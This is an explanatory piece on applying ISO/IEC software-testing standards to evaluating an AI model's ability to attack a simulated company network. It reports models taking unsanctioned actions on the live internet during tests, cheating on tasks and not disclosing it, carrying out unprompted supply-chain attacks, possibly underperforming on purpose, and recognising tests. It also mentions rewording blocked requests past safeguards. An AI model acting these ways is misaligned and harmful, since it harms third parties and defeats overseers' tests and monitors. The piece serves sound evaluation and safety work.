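SC 42 is preparing more specific guidance for generative AI. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* is an early draft with placeholders for the number and date on its cover. DIN's catalogue entry for the project, *Information technology*, gives a start date of February 2025 and lists it as a committee draft, ISO/IEC CD TS 25568.

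The early draft includes a hazard that TS 42119-2 leaves testers to identify for themselves. One of the draft's eight objectives is that generated knowledge should pose no catastrophic threat to people, society or the environment. Under this objective, ISO mentions easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information, along with hacking, malware and phishing. It adds that generative systems can already find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. The draft also covers models that act differently when unsupervised.

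But the draft has no text under its headings for assessing the consequences and likelihood of each risk, so an evaluator would learn to include hacking but not how to rate it. The draft also describes test data and the way people carry out tests as the same source of risk as in conventional AI. That seems wrong for dangerous capabilities, where weak testing makes a model appear safer. The committee draft may have corrected both points.

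### Developers' thresholds as test objectives

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, start from the harm and work back to the ability that would make it possible. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability if the risk of severe harm is plausible, measurable, new compared with existing technology, and either immediate or irreversible. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. This is a version of the separate rule for severe harm, since reaching a threshold triggers safeguards without anyone having to estimate how often an attack will happen.

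In cybersecurity, OpenAI treats a model as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so by automating complete operations against reasonably hardened (well-protected) targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways to reach Critical:

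- The model finds previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and builds working exploits for them without human intervention.
- The model devises and carries out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when it has only a high-level goal.

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds serve a similar purpose for chemical and biological weapons, with CB-2 covering only novel ones. An evaluator of network attacks can use the same approach but would need different thresholds.

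The running task resembles the second route to Critical, whose wording helps in designing the test. "Hardened" means that the simulated network needs up-to-date software and some defences. "Only a high-level goal" means that the instructions should name the protected file and let the model work out how to reach it. A success on an undefended network, or with hints from a human, would be evidence of a lesser ability. The wording gives no numbers, so the evaluator still has to decide how many runs and how many successes are enough.

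A model can be rated Critical by either of two routes, so the rating alone does not show whether it can complete the running task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach this level, and attributed this to its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems. A model with that ability could still fail halfway through navigating a company network.

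OpenAI's practice also shows how to plan when the likelihood is unknown. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quoted the company as planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels". GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a type of hacking contest, in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A likelihood rating based on the August result would have been out of date within three months. When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra in August 2026, it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, without waiting for a final verdict.

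*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the High threshold as vague and the Critical threshold as extremely high. The High threshold is still vague, since evaluators can disagree about what counts as "reasonably hardened". But a model reached the Critical threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published it, so its height did not justify leaving it out of a test plan. The same commentary treats cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes when a company can withdraw its model, because small incidents will probably come before large ones. That argument does not cover an unreleased model that acts without being asked, as in the Hugging Face breach.

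A developer can also change its own thresholds. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, although Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version in late October. The test plan should record which version it uses. It should also draw on other risk lists, because OpenAI tracks only three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

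### When the test item has many uses

Some definitions in 29119-2 fit a general-purpose model badly. ISO defines product risk as the risk that a product is defective in its function, quality or structure, which may not cover a model that attacks a network on request. "Security testing" covers how well the test item and its data are protected from unauthorised people, so it applies to theft of the model but not to attacks by the model. An evaluator will therefore not find a ready-made test type for the running task under "security testing".

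The definition of a test basis, the information from which testers design their tests, is flexible enough to include an undocumented understanding of the required behaviour as well as a specification. A description of an attacker, a target and a method can therefore replace a missing specification, though the evaluator should write it down so that others can challenge it. No plan can cover every use of a general-purpose model this way, so the evaluator picks a few dangerous uses and reports results only for those.

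29119-2 also has testers build a "test model" to help design the test. This is a simplified picture of the test item, not an AI model, and can be a diagram of states and the transitions between them. For the network attack, the states could describe an attacker who is outside the network, controls one machine, has credentials, is inside the file server or has the file. Each transition is something to test. The evaluator can start some runs with the credentials already supplied, to see whether the AI model could finish an attack that it usually fails to begin.

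The evaluator also has to decide how much of the finished product to test:

| What the evaluator tests | Closest level in TS 42119-2 | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The model in its harness, with safeguards disabled | Model testing | Can the model carry out the attack? |
| The model with its safeguards | System testing | Can a determined user still get it to attack? |
| The deployed service, with accounts, monitoring and staff | Acceptance testing, then repeated tests in operation | Would the provider notice the attack and stop it in time? |

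The boundaries are rough. A language model cannot attack anything without tools, so even the first row involves more than the model. Refusal training is a safeguard, but it changes the model rather than the software around it.

The answers can differ from row to row. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI released Terra to developers and to paying ChatGPT users on several plans, with the protections it had built for Astra. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that GPT-6 Cyber went only to a small group of vetted customers. The two services need different tests because Terra's safety depends heavily on its safeguards, while GPT-6 Cyber's depends heavily on who is allowed to use it. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the first row matters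 most, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model without the provider.

### A test plan for the network attack

The test plan headings in 29119-3 (ISO, 2021) include context, assumptions, stakeholders, risk register, test strategy, staffing and schedule. The short plan below uses invented figures and covers the parts that determine what the test can show.

| Line | Content | Supplied by |
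|---|---|---|
| Process and records | Follow 29119-2 and 29119-3 | Standard |
| Stakeholders | The developer, the evaluator and companies that an attacker could target | Evaluator |
| Main risk | Someone uses the model to attack company networks | Evaluator |
| Priority | Severity 5, so the team tests it whatever its likelihood | Evaluator |
| Risk from the test | The model leaves the simulation and attacks a real machine | Evaluator |
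| Objective | Find out whether the model can copy the protected file from a hardened network, with only the goal and no human help | Evaluator, adapting OpenAI's Critical threshold |
| Levels | Model testing, then system testing with safeguards | Standard |
| Design technique | Tests based on a diagram of states and transitions | Standard |
| States and transitions | Five states, from outside the network to possession of the file | Evaluator |
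| Completion criteria | 100 full runs and 20 runs from each later state, even if an early run succeeds | Evaluator |
| Highest acceptable success rate | A figure with a written justification, fixed before the first run | Evaluator |
| Repetition | Repeat the model tests periodically | Standard |
| Trigger for an extra repeat | Any new version of the model or major improvement in its tools | Evaluator |

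## Preparing the model and the test environment

Before the first run of the network attack test, someone has to choose an exact version of the model and build a network for it to attack. The 29119 series calls the thing under test the "test item" and its surroundings during the test the "test environment". The trained pedestrian detector is a test item, and the computer or car that runs it is its test environment. The division is less clear for a language model, because the harness could count as part of the test item or the test environment.

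### Setting up under 29119-2

29119-2 has a separate process for the test environment. Standards Australia (2022) lists its four activities in the Australian edition: establish the environment, prepare the test data, maintain the environment and maintain the data. ISO/IEC (2026) give more detail in DIS 33063, a draft model for assessing how well an organisation carries out the processes in 29119-2. Testers collect the requirements for the environment, build it, install and configure the test item, and report the status of each requirement before testing starts. During the test, they keep an execution log of the "operational configuration", the test cases, the times and the person responsible. Afterwards, they restore the environment to a state agreed in advance.

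These steps suit the network attack well. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2021) defines a test's "actual results" to include observed conditions of the test environment. If the model changes a password on a simulated server, that change is part of the result. The next run then needs a fresh copy of the network, so that the model can't benefit from damage it did in an earlier run.

The standards are less specific about how to identify the version under test. Judging by its contents list, 29119-3 gives many of its documents a unique identifier but has no separate heading for the version of the test item. The "operational configuration" in the draft of 33063 comes closest. A carmaker can identify its detector by a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An evaluator who reaches a language model over the internet may only have a product name, and the developer can change the model or its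 filters without changing that name. The evaluator should record the most precise version name available and ask the developer to confirm that nothing changed during the test. ISO suggests continuous testing for AI systems that can change their behaviour in production, which would also help detect such changes.

### Simulators and scenarios

Clause 10 of TR 29119-11 covers test environments in about two pages, with headings on environments for AI-based systems, deriving test scenarios, and the scenarios and environments that regulators use. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020) defines a simulator as a device, program or system that behaves like a given system when it receives "a set of controlled inputs".

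This definition fits the detector better than the network. A carmaker can choose every simulated street, and the detector only has to mark the people in it. In the network attack, the model chooses its own commands, and each command affects what it can do next. The simulated servers therefore have to respond realistically to commands that nobody planned for. If a server rejects a command that would work on a real one, an attack may fail because of the simulation.

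Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, reviewed TR 29119-11 critically but found it helpful that clause 10 suggests designing test environments around known problems, such as those described in accident reports, as well as system requirements. It objected that the clause doesn't explain how to turn an accident report into an environment. For the detector, a carmaker could reconstruct the light, weather and street layout of past collisions. For the network, the evaluator could reproduce mistakes described in reports of real break-ins, such as reused passwords, but should change the details because the model may have been trained on the same reports.

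AT*SQA's *Test Environments for AI-Based Systems*, a guide for software testers, recommends replicating the conditions under which the system will operate. A carmaker knows roughly what these conditions are, but the evaluator of a general-purpose model doesn't, because attackers can build a new harness after the test.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026 its publisher released scores for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses on the same day. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's reasoning between requests and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue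 it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the benchmark's semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. They come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 percentage points. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, so a smaller budget does not explain the lower score.

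*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

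OpenAI had a commercial reason to find this fault. A developer has less reason to look for such faults when its model scores low on the network attack, so the evaluator has to check for them independently.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. It now labels the two sets of results separately. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains why the labels matter. Many reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

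Even a test with the Provider Adapter may understate what a model can do. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run its own code. Astra wrote a set of tools for each game, including programs to search for solutions and plan moves. A model that can write and run programs on a simulated network could do something similar. The evaluator is trying to find out what a capable attacker could get out of the model, and that attacker can combine any of these features.

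### Budget, elicitation and safeguards

The token budget for each run also affects how well a model does (a token is a word or part of a word). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, a task very close to the running example. It gave some models up to 100 million tokens and measured the average number of steps they completed. Models kept making progress as the budget grew, with no obvious ceiling even at 100 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have understated what some of them could do. For several models, AISI had only five runs at the largest budgets, so those averages are less certain.

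Elicitation means getting the best performance a model is capable of. An evaluator can rewrite the instructions, add tools, train the model further or study failed runs. This takes time and skilled people. Two teams with the same model and the same simulated network can get different results because one put more work into elicitation.

Safeguards also change the result. Developers often use classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse. If a classifier blocks the first step of an attack, the run provides evidence about the classifier but shows little about whether the model could have completed the attack. According to OpenAI, AISI disabled the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol for one evaluation in 2026 to measure its underlying capability. SecurityBrief UK, a trade news site, reported that the configurations AISI tested were not available commercially.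 A success without classifiers therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary customer could get the same result. Whether a customer could is a question for the plan's system tests.

Because of these choices, a general-purpose model has no single behaviour to test. Even three options each for the harness, tools, budget, elicitation and safeguards give 3⁵ = 243 configurations, and testing each one 100 times would take 24,300 runs. A detector's maker, by contrast, fixes its settings before sale and can test it as customers will use it.

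If the model copies the protected file by a genuine attack, it can do so in at least one configuration, but a failure shows only that it did not do so in the configuration tested. Failures become more informative as the evaluator tries stronger configurations and finds that further improvements no longer help.

The evaluator can also check whether the set-up is to blame. A human expert could attack the simulated network through the same interface to confirm that the file is reachable. The model could also perform an easy task in the harness, such as logging in with a password it has been given. If the model fails at that, the evaluator should repair the harness before counting any runs. With these checks done, a negative result could read (with invented figures):

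> In 100 runs of up to 100 million tokens each, this version of the model did not copy the protected file. It ran with its classifiers disabled and used the harness in the appendix. Before the runs, two specialists spent four weeks improving the instructions and tools.

A reader can see from this what someone else might do differently. "The model can't attack a company network" hides all of it.

The ISO/IEC standards don't appear to include a step for elicitation. TS 42119-2 has no heading or definition for it, and the practices in the draft of 33063 go no further than installing and configuring the test item. The definition of regression testing in 29119-2 is more useful because it covers repeat tests after a change to either the test item or its operational environment. This supports the test plan's extra repeat after a major improvement in the model's tools.

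### When the model recognises the test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it detects that it is being tested. The clues can be as simple as a company network with no employees or a file called "flag". If the model then behaves differently, the result may not hold outside the test.

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on training to reduce covert misbehaviour. Covert misbehaviour fell after the training, but the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model may therefore have behaved better partly because it recognised the tests. These rates come from a 2025 model and tests of covert behaviour, so they are a poor guide to how often a 2026 model would recognise a simulated network. The evaluator has to measure that for the model and network in question.

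Whether the model knows it is being tested matters more for some questions than for others. The running task tests whether the model can carry out the attack, so the evaluator can tell it that this is an authorised exercise. Awareness may even help, since the model has less reason to refuse. The danger is that the model deliberately performs below its ability because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Awareness is a more serious problem when testing whether the model would attack a network unasked. A model that avoids the attack only because it recognises the test could pass and still attack a real company.

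An evaluator can look for awareness of being tested by counting how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning. The count is probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Evaluators also can't always read the reasoning. ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that Astra preserved in the Provider Adapter harness, so an outside evaluator might have to choose between the harness with the best performance and a readable record of the model's reasoning. Evaluators can also run the same task on two networks, one obviously artificial and one with realistic files and staff activity, and compare the results. A difference would suggest that the model responds to how realistic the network looks, although the realistic network might just be harder to attack.

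None of the published standards appears to include a step to account for systems that can recognise when they are being tested, judging by the headings and definitions of TS 42119-2 and the contents lists of 29119-2 and 29119-3. This is understandable, since most software works the same way whether or not it is being tested. The best-known exception is the software in Volkswagen's diesel engines, which detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers programmed it to do this, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The two specifications in preparation, on red teaming and generative text systems, would be natural places for such a step.

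### When the test environment is a hazard

A test can also harm people outside it, so a carmaker that tries out a detector on a public road keeps a driver at the wheel. Tests on a simulated network can carry this risk too, even though the companies in it aren't real. In 2026, models under test reached real systems.

In one of these cases, AISI asked models to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag, a hidden string that proves success. According to OpenAI's later description, the instructions identified the networks the models could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. AISI also gave the models live internet access so they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, AISI had not explicitly told the models what they were forbidden to do on the internet.

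AISI ran this challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, about 8%, a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose classifiers were disabled. These totals are not enough to compare how likely the two models are to do this, because they leave out how many of the 122 runs each model had.

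The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It stopped the tests, isolated the affected environments and later that day disabled all access to the models it had been testing. The response was quick, but the problem may have begun before AISI noticed it. SecurityBrief UK reported that AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or stop out-of-scope actions as they happen. It is also restricting internet access and reviewing its test designs so that containment doesn't depend on a model following the limits.

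The last change is the most important. An instruction to stay inside the simulation is part of what the evaluator is testing, since the model may ignore it. The Decoder reported that all five models in another AISI study tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks even though the rules were clear. A block on outside connections still works when a model breaks the rules, but only if the block has no flaws, and the models in the Hugging Face breach were also supposed to be isolated.

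Stronger containment can make a test less realistic. Without internet access, a model may fail because it can't download a tool that any human attacker would have. The evaluator can reduce this problem by copying common tools and reference material into the simulation in advance. If the model still tries to use something that isn't there, the report should mention it, because its absence may explain a failure.

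Simulation also lets evaluators study this behaviour without exposing anyone to it. On 28 September 2026 AISI published results from simulated tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or a supplier that the target relies on. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra, with its cyber classifiers switched off, and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize, however, saw no evidence that Astra tried to leave its sandbox while playing puzzle games. A model that stays within bounds on one task may not do so on another, so evaluators still need containment even if an earlier test went well.

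The standards focus on keeping the test environment in working order. In the draft of 33063, testers build the environment, maintain it and restore it afterwards, but no listed practice checks that the test item can't get out of it. The clean-up step also covers only the test environment, whereas AISI had to work with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove material that a model had left on the site.

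The 29119 series is more helpful once something has gone wrong. The definition of an incident in 29119-2 covers any unexpected event during a project, and the incident report in 29119-3 has headings for context, severity, risk and status. For the network attack, the evaluator should add a containment check to the conditions for starting a run. Someone with the authority to stop the run should also watch it, and have contact details ready in case it affects an outside company.

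### What the record needs

The table lists the facts someone would need to repeat the network attack or challenge its result. The last column is based on the contents list of 29119-3 and the draft of 33063, so "general" means a broad heading could cover the fact but doesn't name it.

| Fact to record | Do the standards ask for it? |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, and whether it changed during the test | General: operational configuration |
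| Date and time of each run, and who was responsible | Yes: execution log |
| Machines, software versions and defences in the simulated network | Yes: environment requirements and readiness report |
| Instructions and any hints | Yes: test case inputs and test procedure |
| Harness version, tools, and what the model retains between steps | General: operational configuration |
| Reasoning effort, and the limit on tokens, time or money per run | General: operational configuration |
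| Elicitation: who worked on it, for how long, and which configurations they rejected | No |
| Safeguards that were on, off or altered | General: operational configuration |
| Signs that the model recognised the test, and how the evaluator looked for them | No |
| Internet access | General: environment requirements |
| Containment check before each run, and who could stop the run | No |
| Faults in the harness or network, and changes to the plan | Yes: incident reports and deviations from planned testing |
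| State of the simulated network after each run | Yes: actual results |
| Effects outside the test environment, and their clean-up | General: incident report |

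## Deciding whether a test has passed

Anyone with an employee's contract can check whether a payroll program pays that employee the right amount. Testers of such software can assume that someone knows the right answer. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) calls this the "oracle assumption". The assumption fails for search engines and other programs with complex output, where there may be no way to tell whether a result is correct, or checking each one may take too long.

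### What a verdict rests on

*Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid et al., 2026) gives several reasons why AI systems cause the test oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing the right answer. An AI system may produce different outputs for the same input, its specification may be incomplete, its task may be too complex for a person to check, and people can disagree about what a good answer is. The syllabus comes from ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers, and is not a standard. But its co-author Stuart Reid is also a convenor of JWG 2, so it is a good guide to how people who write the standards understand the techniques.

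Johner Institute doubts that the oracle problem is as general as the 2020 report, TR 29119-11, suggests. A maker of medical devices who claimed not to know the desired output would probably have trouble getting the device certified. The maker has to label each test image to say whether the system should find a tumour in it. The pedestrian detector's test images can be labelled too, so its oracle problem is mostly the cost and accuracy of the labels. The network attack has no such labels, because many different sequences of commands would work.

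Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, suggest asking what one would cite to defend a verdict. Their example is a program that decides whether 1900 was a leap year. One test might be based on the written calendar rule, while another might be written by a language model from memory. The two tests could look identical, but only the first has a written source that a doubter can consult. Just over half of the studies they reviewed used no specification. Those studies concern language models that test other software, but the question is just as useful when the language model is the test item. For the network attack, the evaluator would cite the copied file and the record of how the model obtained it.

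### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing replaces the missing answer with a relation between two tests. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether it does. For the pedestrian detector, the steps could be:

1. Run the detector on a street photograph. It draws boxes around two adults, and the labels confirm both.
2. Reduce the brightness of every pixel by 20%.
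3. Run the detector on the darker image.
4. Compare the results. Nobody in the picture has moved, so the detector should draw the same two boxes, give or take a few pixels.

If a box disappears in the darker image, the tester has found a failure without anyone labelling that image. A carmaker with 1,000 labelled photographs could dim each to five levels and get 5,000 more tests without any further labelling.

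The technique also works on unlabelled photographs, but then it finds only inconsistencies, so a detector that misses the same man in both images passes. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with other techniques, and they warn that an incorrect relation can create false confidence. The relation here is sound at 20% because a person can still see everyone in the image. At 95% the picture is nearly black, and losing a box may be the right response. The carmaker could find the limit by asking people to mark the darkened images. Even within that limit, the test can't show that the detector is safe at night, because a real night scene has glare from headlights and more camera noise than a dimmed photograph.

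Some relations predict a change in the output. For example, if the tester mirrors the photograph, the boxes should switch sides. Others predict only the direction of any change. A detector's confidence, for instance, should not fall as a person in a simulated street comes closer.

On the simulated network, the evaluator can rename every machine and change all the passwords and addresses while leaving the security flaws unchanged. A model that can carry out the attack should still succeed about as often. Because the model may act differently in each run, the evaluator has to compare success rates rather than single runs. Suppose the model copies the file in 12 of 20 runs on the original network and in 4 of 20 on the renamed one. If renaming made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 2% of the time. One explanation would be that the model had seen a published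 solution to the original network during training.

Giving the model a working password or a larger token budget should not lower its success rate. If either does, the evaluator should look for a fault in the harness or signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. But these relations are less certain than the detector's. For example, a model with a larger budget might use it to pursue a long detour and lose track of the goal.

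### Back-to-back and A/B testing

In back-to-back testing, the expected results come from another version of the system, which ISO/IEC call a pseudo-oracle. This can be an existing system, one built by an independent team or one written in a different programming language. The carmaker could run its own detector and a supplier's detector on 10,000 unlabelled images and ask a person to inspect only the images on which the detectors disagree. If they disagree on 200, the person has 98% fewer images to inspect.

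The saving depends on trusting the images on which the detectors agree, but both could have missed the same person. Suppose each detector misses 1% of people. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person about once in 10,000 cases. If half of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as training images without wheelchair users, both miss the same person about once in 200 cases. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues advise against shared software components for this reason, but admit that developers widely reuse open-source AI components. Mughal and Bilal consider independence weakest when one language model writes several versions of a program and the tester treats the output they agree on as correct.

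A second language model is a poor pseudo-oracle for the network attack. If it succeeds where the first model failed, the two may differ in ability, and neither result is wrong. Comparing two versions of the network is more useful. The evaluator can record the commands from a successful run and replay them on an isolated network of real machines with the same software. If a command works only in the simulation, the model may have succeeded because of a flaw in the simulation.

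A/B testing compares two versions statistically to find out which performs better overall, not to find individual defects. A carmaker could install an updated detector in half of its test cars and count missed people and false alarms per 1,000 kilometres in each half. The result would show which version is better but not whether either is good enough, so the carmaker would still need the requirements from its specification.

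For the network attack, the evaluator can use A/B testing to improve elicitation. The evaluator runs the same model 50 times in each of two harnesses, with the same budget, and keeps the harness with more successes. The final measurement should use new runs, because the winner of a noisy comparison has often been somewhat lucky and its score tends to be too high.

### Combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing helps testers choose inputs, but they still need an oracle for each one. Suppose the carmaker wants to vary the light, the weather, the distance, and the person's posture and clothing in a street scene. With four values for each of these five settings, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. In pairwise testing, the most popular form of combinatorial testing, the tester only needs to include each pair of values from two different settings in at least one test.

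Five settings form 10 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 combinations to cover. A single test covers 10 of them, one for each pair of settings, so at least 16 tests are needed. The 16 tests in this table, one per cell, are enough.

| Light | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 10 m, standing, dark clothes | 20 m, walking, pale clothes | 30 m, crouching, patterned clothes | 40 m, in a wheelchair, reflective clothes |
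| Dusk | 20 m, crouching, reflective clothes | 10 m, in a wheelchair, patterned clothes | 40 m, standing, pale clothes | 30 m, walking, dark clothes |
| Street lamps | 30 m, in a wheelchair, pale clothes | 40 m, crouching, dark clothes | 10 m, walking, reflective clothes | 20 m, standing, patterned clothes |
| Headlights only | 40 m, walking, patterned clothes | 30 m, standing, reflective clothes | 20 m, in a wheelchair, dark clothes | 10 m, crouching, pale clothes |

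Any two values from different settings, such as a wheelchair and dark clothes, appear together in exactly one test, but many combinations of three values never appear. A detector that misses everyone in dark clothes at dusk in the rain would pass all 16 tests, because the person in the only test with both dusk and rain wears patterned clothes.

The Johner Institute complained that the 2020 report does not explain whether combinatorial testing works for image data. It can work if the tester varies the scene rather than individual pixels, as in the table, but someone then has to photograph or simulate each scene.

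An evaluator of the network attack could use the same table for the harness, tools, token budget, elicitation and safeguards. With four options for each and 100 runs per configuration, pairwise testing would reduce the total from 102,400 runs to 1,600. But the technique works best when one or two settings are enough to trigger a fault. A dangerous capability may appear only when all five settings favour the attack, and a careless choice of 16 tests could leave out that configuration. The top-left test combines the first option for every setting, so the evaluator can include that configuration by listing the option most favourable to the attack first. This test should also get far more runs than the others, since it is the most likely to reveal the capability.

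### Exploratory and adversarial testing

In exploratory testing, testers invent each test on the spot, using what they know and the results of earlier tests. A tester who sees a pedestrian detector miss a man under an umbrella might next try a woman carrying a large box. Whether a test passes usually depends on the tester's judgement, so the tester should write down what happened and why it counts as a failure.

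This approach suits general-purpose models because it can reveal abilities that the test plan doesn't list. In the network attack, a security specialist who reads the first ten runs might notice that the model always stops after a failed login, and could then change the error message to see whether the model continues. An exploratory session that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find, since another tester might have tried something else.

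Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for failures. ISO/IEC define an adversarial example as a working input with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. The unchanged image provides the oracle, because altering a few pixels doesn't change where people are in the street. Dimming the photograph relies on the same relation, but in adversarial testing the tester looks for the change most likely to break it.

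A tester who knows the detector's weights can calculate which pixels influence it most. Without the weights, the tester can build a similar model, find images that fool it and try them on the detector, assuming that similar models make similar mistakes. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues also mention brute force, in which the tester tries a vast number of changes and hopes some work.

The closest equivalent for a language model is to reword a request that its safeguards block until the model complies. This belongs in the system tests. It doesn't fit the ISO/IEC definition well, because the definition requires an incorrect result and the model may carry out the requested attack perfectly. When the safeguards are off, the evaluator can instead make small changes to the network, such as adding a decoy password, to see how easily an attack fails.

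### An introduction, not a manual

Johner Institute found the 2020 report superficial. In its view, the report names many ideas but seldom gives readers instructions, and its section on adversarial examples describes the attacks without explaining how to test a system's resistance to them. The institute also thought the report reflected more knowledge of software engineering than of machine learning. It concluded that the report "does NOT describe the state of the art" and that auditors should not ask for it.

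The criticism that the report lacks depth is fair. Judging by the contents list, it covers combinatorial, back-to-back, A/B, metamorphic and exploratory testing in little more than three pages, which is too short for worked examples like the ones above. But ISO/IEC wrote it primarily for testers who are new to AI, and the institute accepts that it can serve as an introduction. The institute was reviewing the report for makers of medical devices, who need methods they can defend to an auditor.

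The title does include the word "guidelines", though, and the introduction mentions data on the state of the art, so readers could reasonably expect more. The institute also objected to the price of 178 Swiss francs, but the report is now free. A tester can use it to learn the vocabulary and the range of techniques, but needs a fuller source to apply them.

### Reaching the target without the attack

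To check whether the model reached its target, the evaluator puts a new random string in the protected file before each run and then sees whether the model returns it. With such a clear target, evaluators can report results like AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 was the second model to solve one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. However, the string shows only that the model obtained the file's contents, not how it obtained them.

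By 2020, ISO/IEC already had a term for the underlying problem, "reward hacking", which means that an agent maximises its reward function "to the detriment of meeting the original objective". The reward function is the score that developers use in training. If they reward a coding model for passing tests, for example, it may learn to edit the tests instead of fixing the code. A model can also use tricks of this kind during an evaluation, when nobody is training it, and evaluators usually call that cheating.

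CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards institute NIST, found that some models looked up solutions to hacking exercises online and others crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking tasks, CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 used an online solution and one in which o3 did.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. NIST does not limit the term to breaches of rules in the prompt. NIST's broader definition is more useful for capability tests. A model that passes a test by crashing a server instead of exploiting a flaw in it may not have broken any stated rule, but its pass is not evidence that it could have exploited the flaw.

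The AISI study, in which every model attempted to cheat, also shows how hard cheating is to detect. According to The Decoder, the share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, their answers did not reliably disclose the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

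For its published capability results, AISI also has people review the transcripts. If the model returns the string in 8 of 100 runs of the network attack, a specialist can read those eight transcripts in full. With thousands of runs, evaluators need automated help. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes AI reviewers that work from a written rubric.

Using an AI reviewer brings back the oracle problem, because someone has to decide whether the reviewer is right. Mughal and Bilal point out that using an AI model as a judge produces a verdict but gives no reason to trust it. The verdict gets some authority from the rubric, which people can inspect. AISI also tested its monitor against known examples of cheating, but these could include only cheating that people had already noticed.

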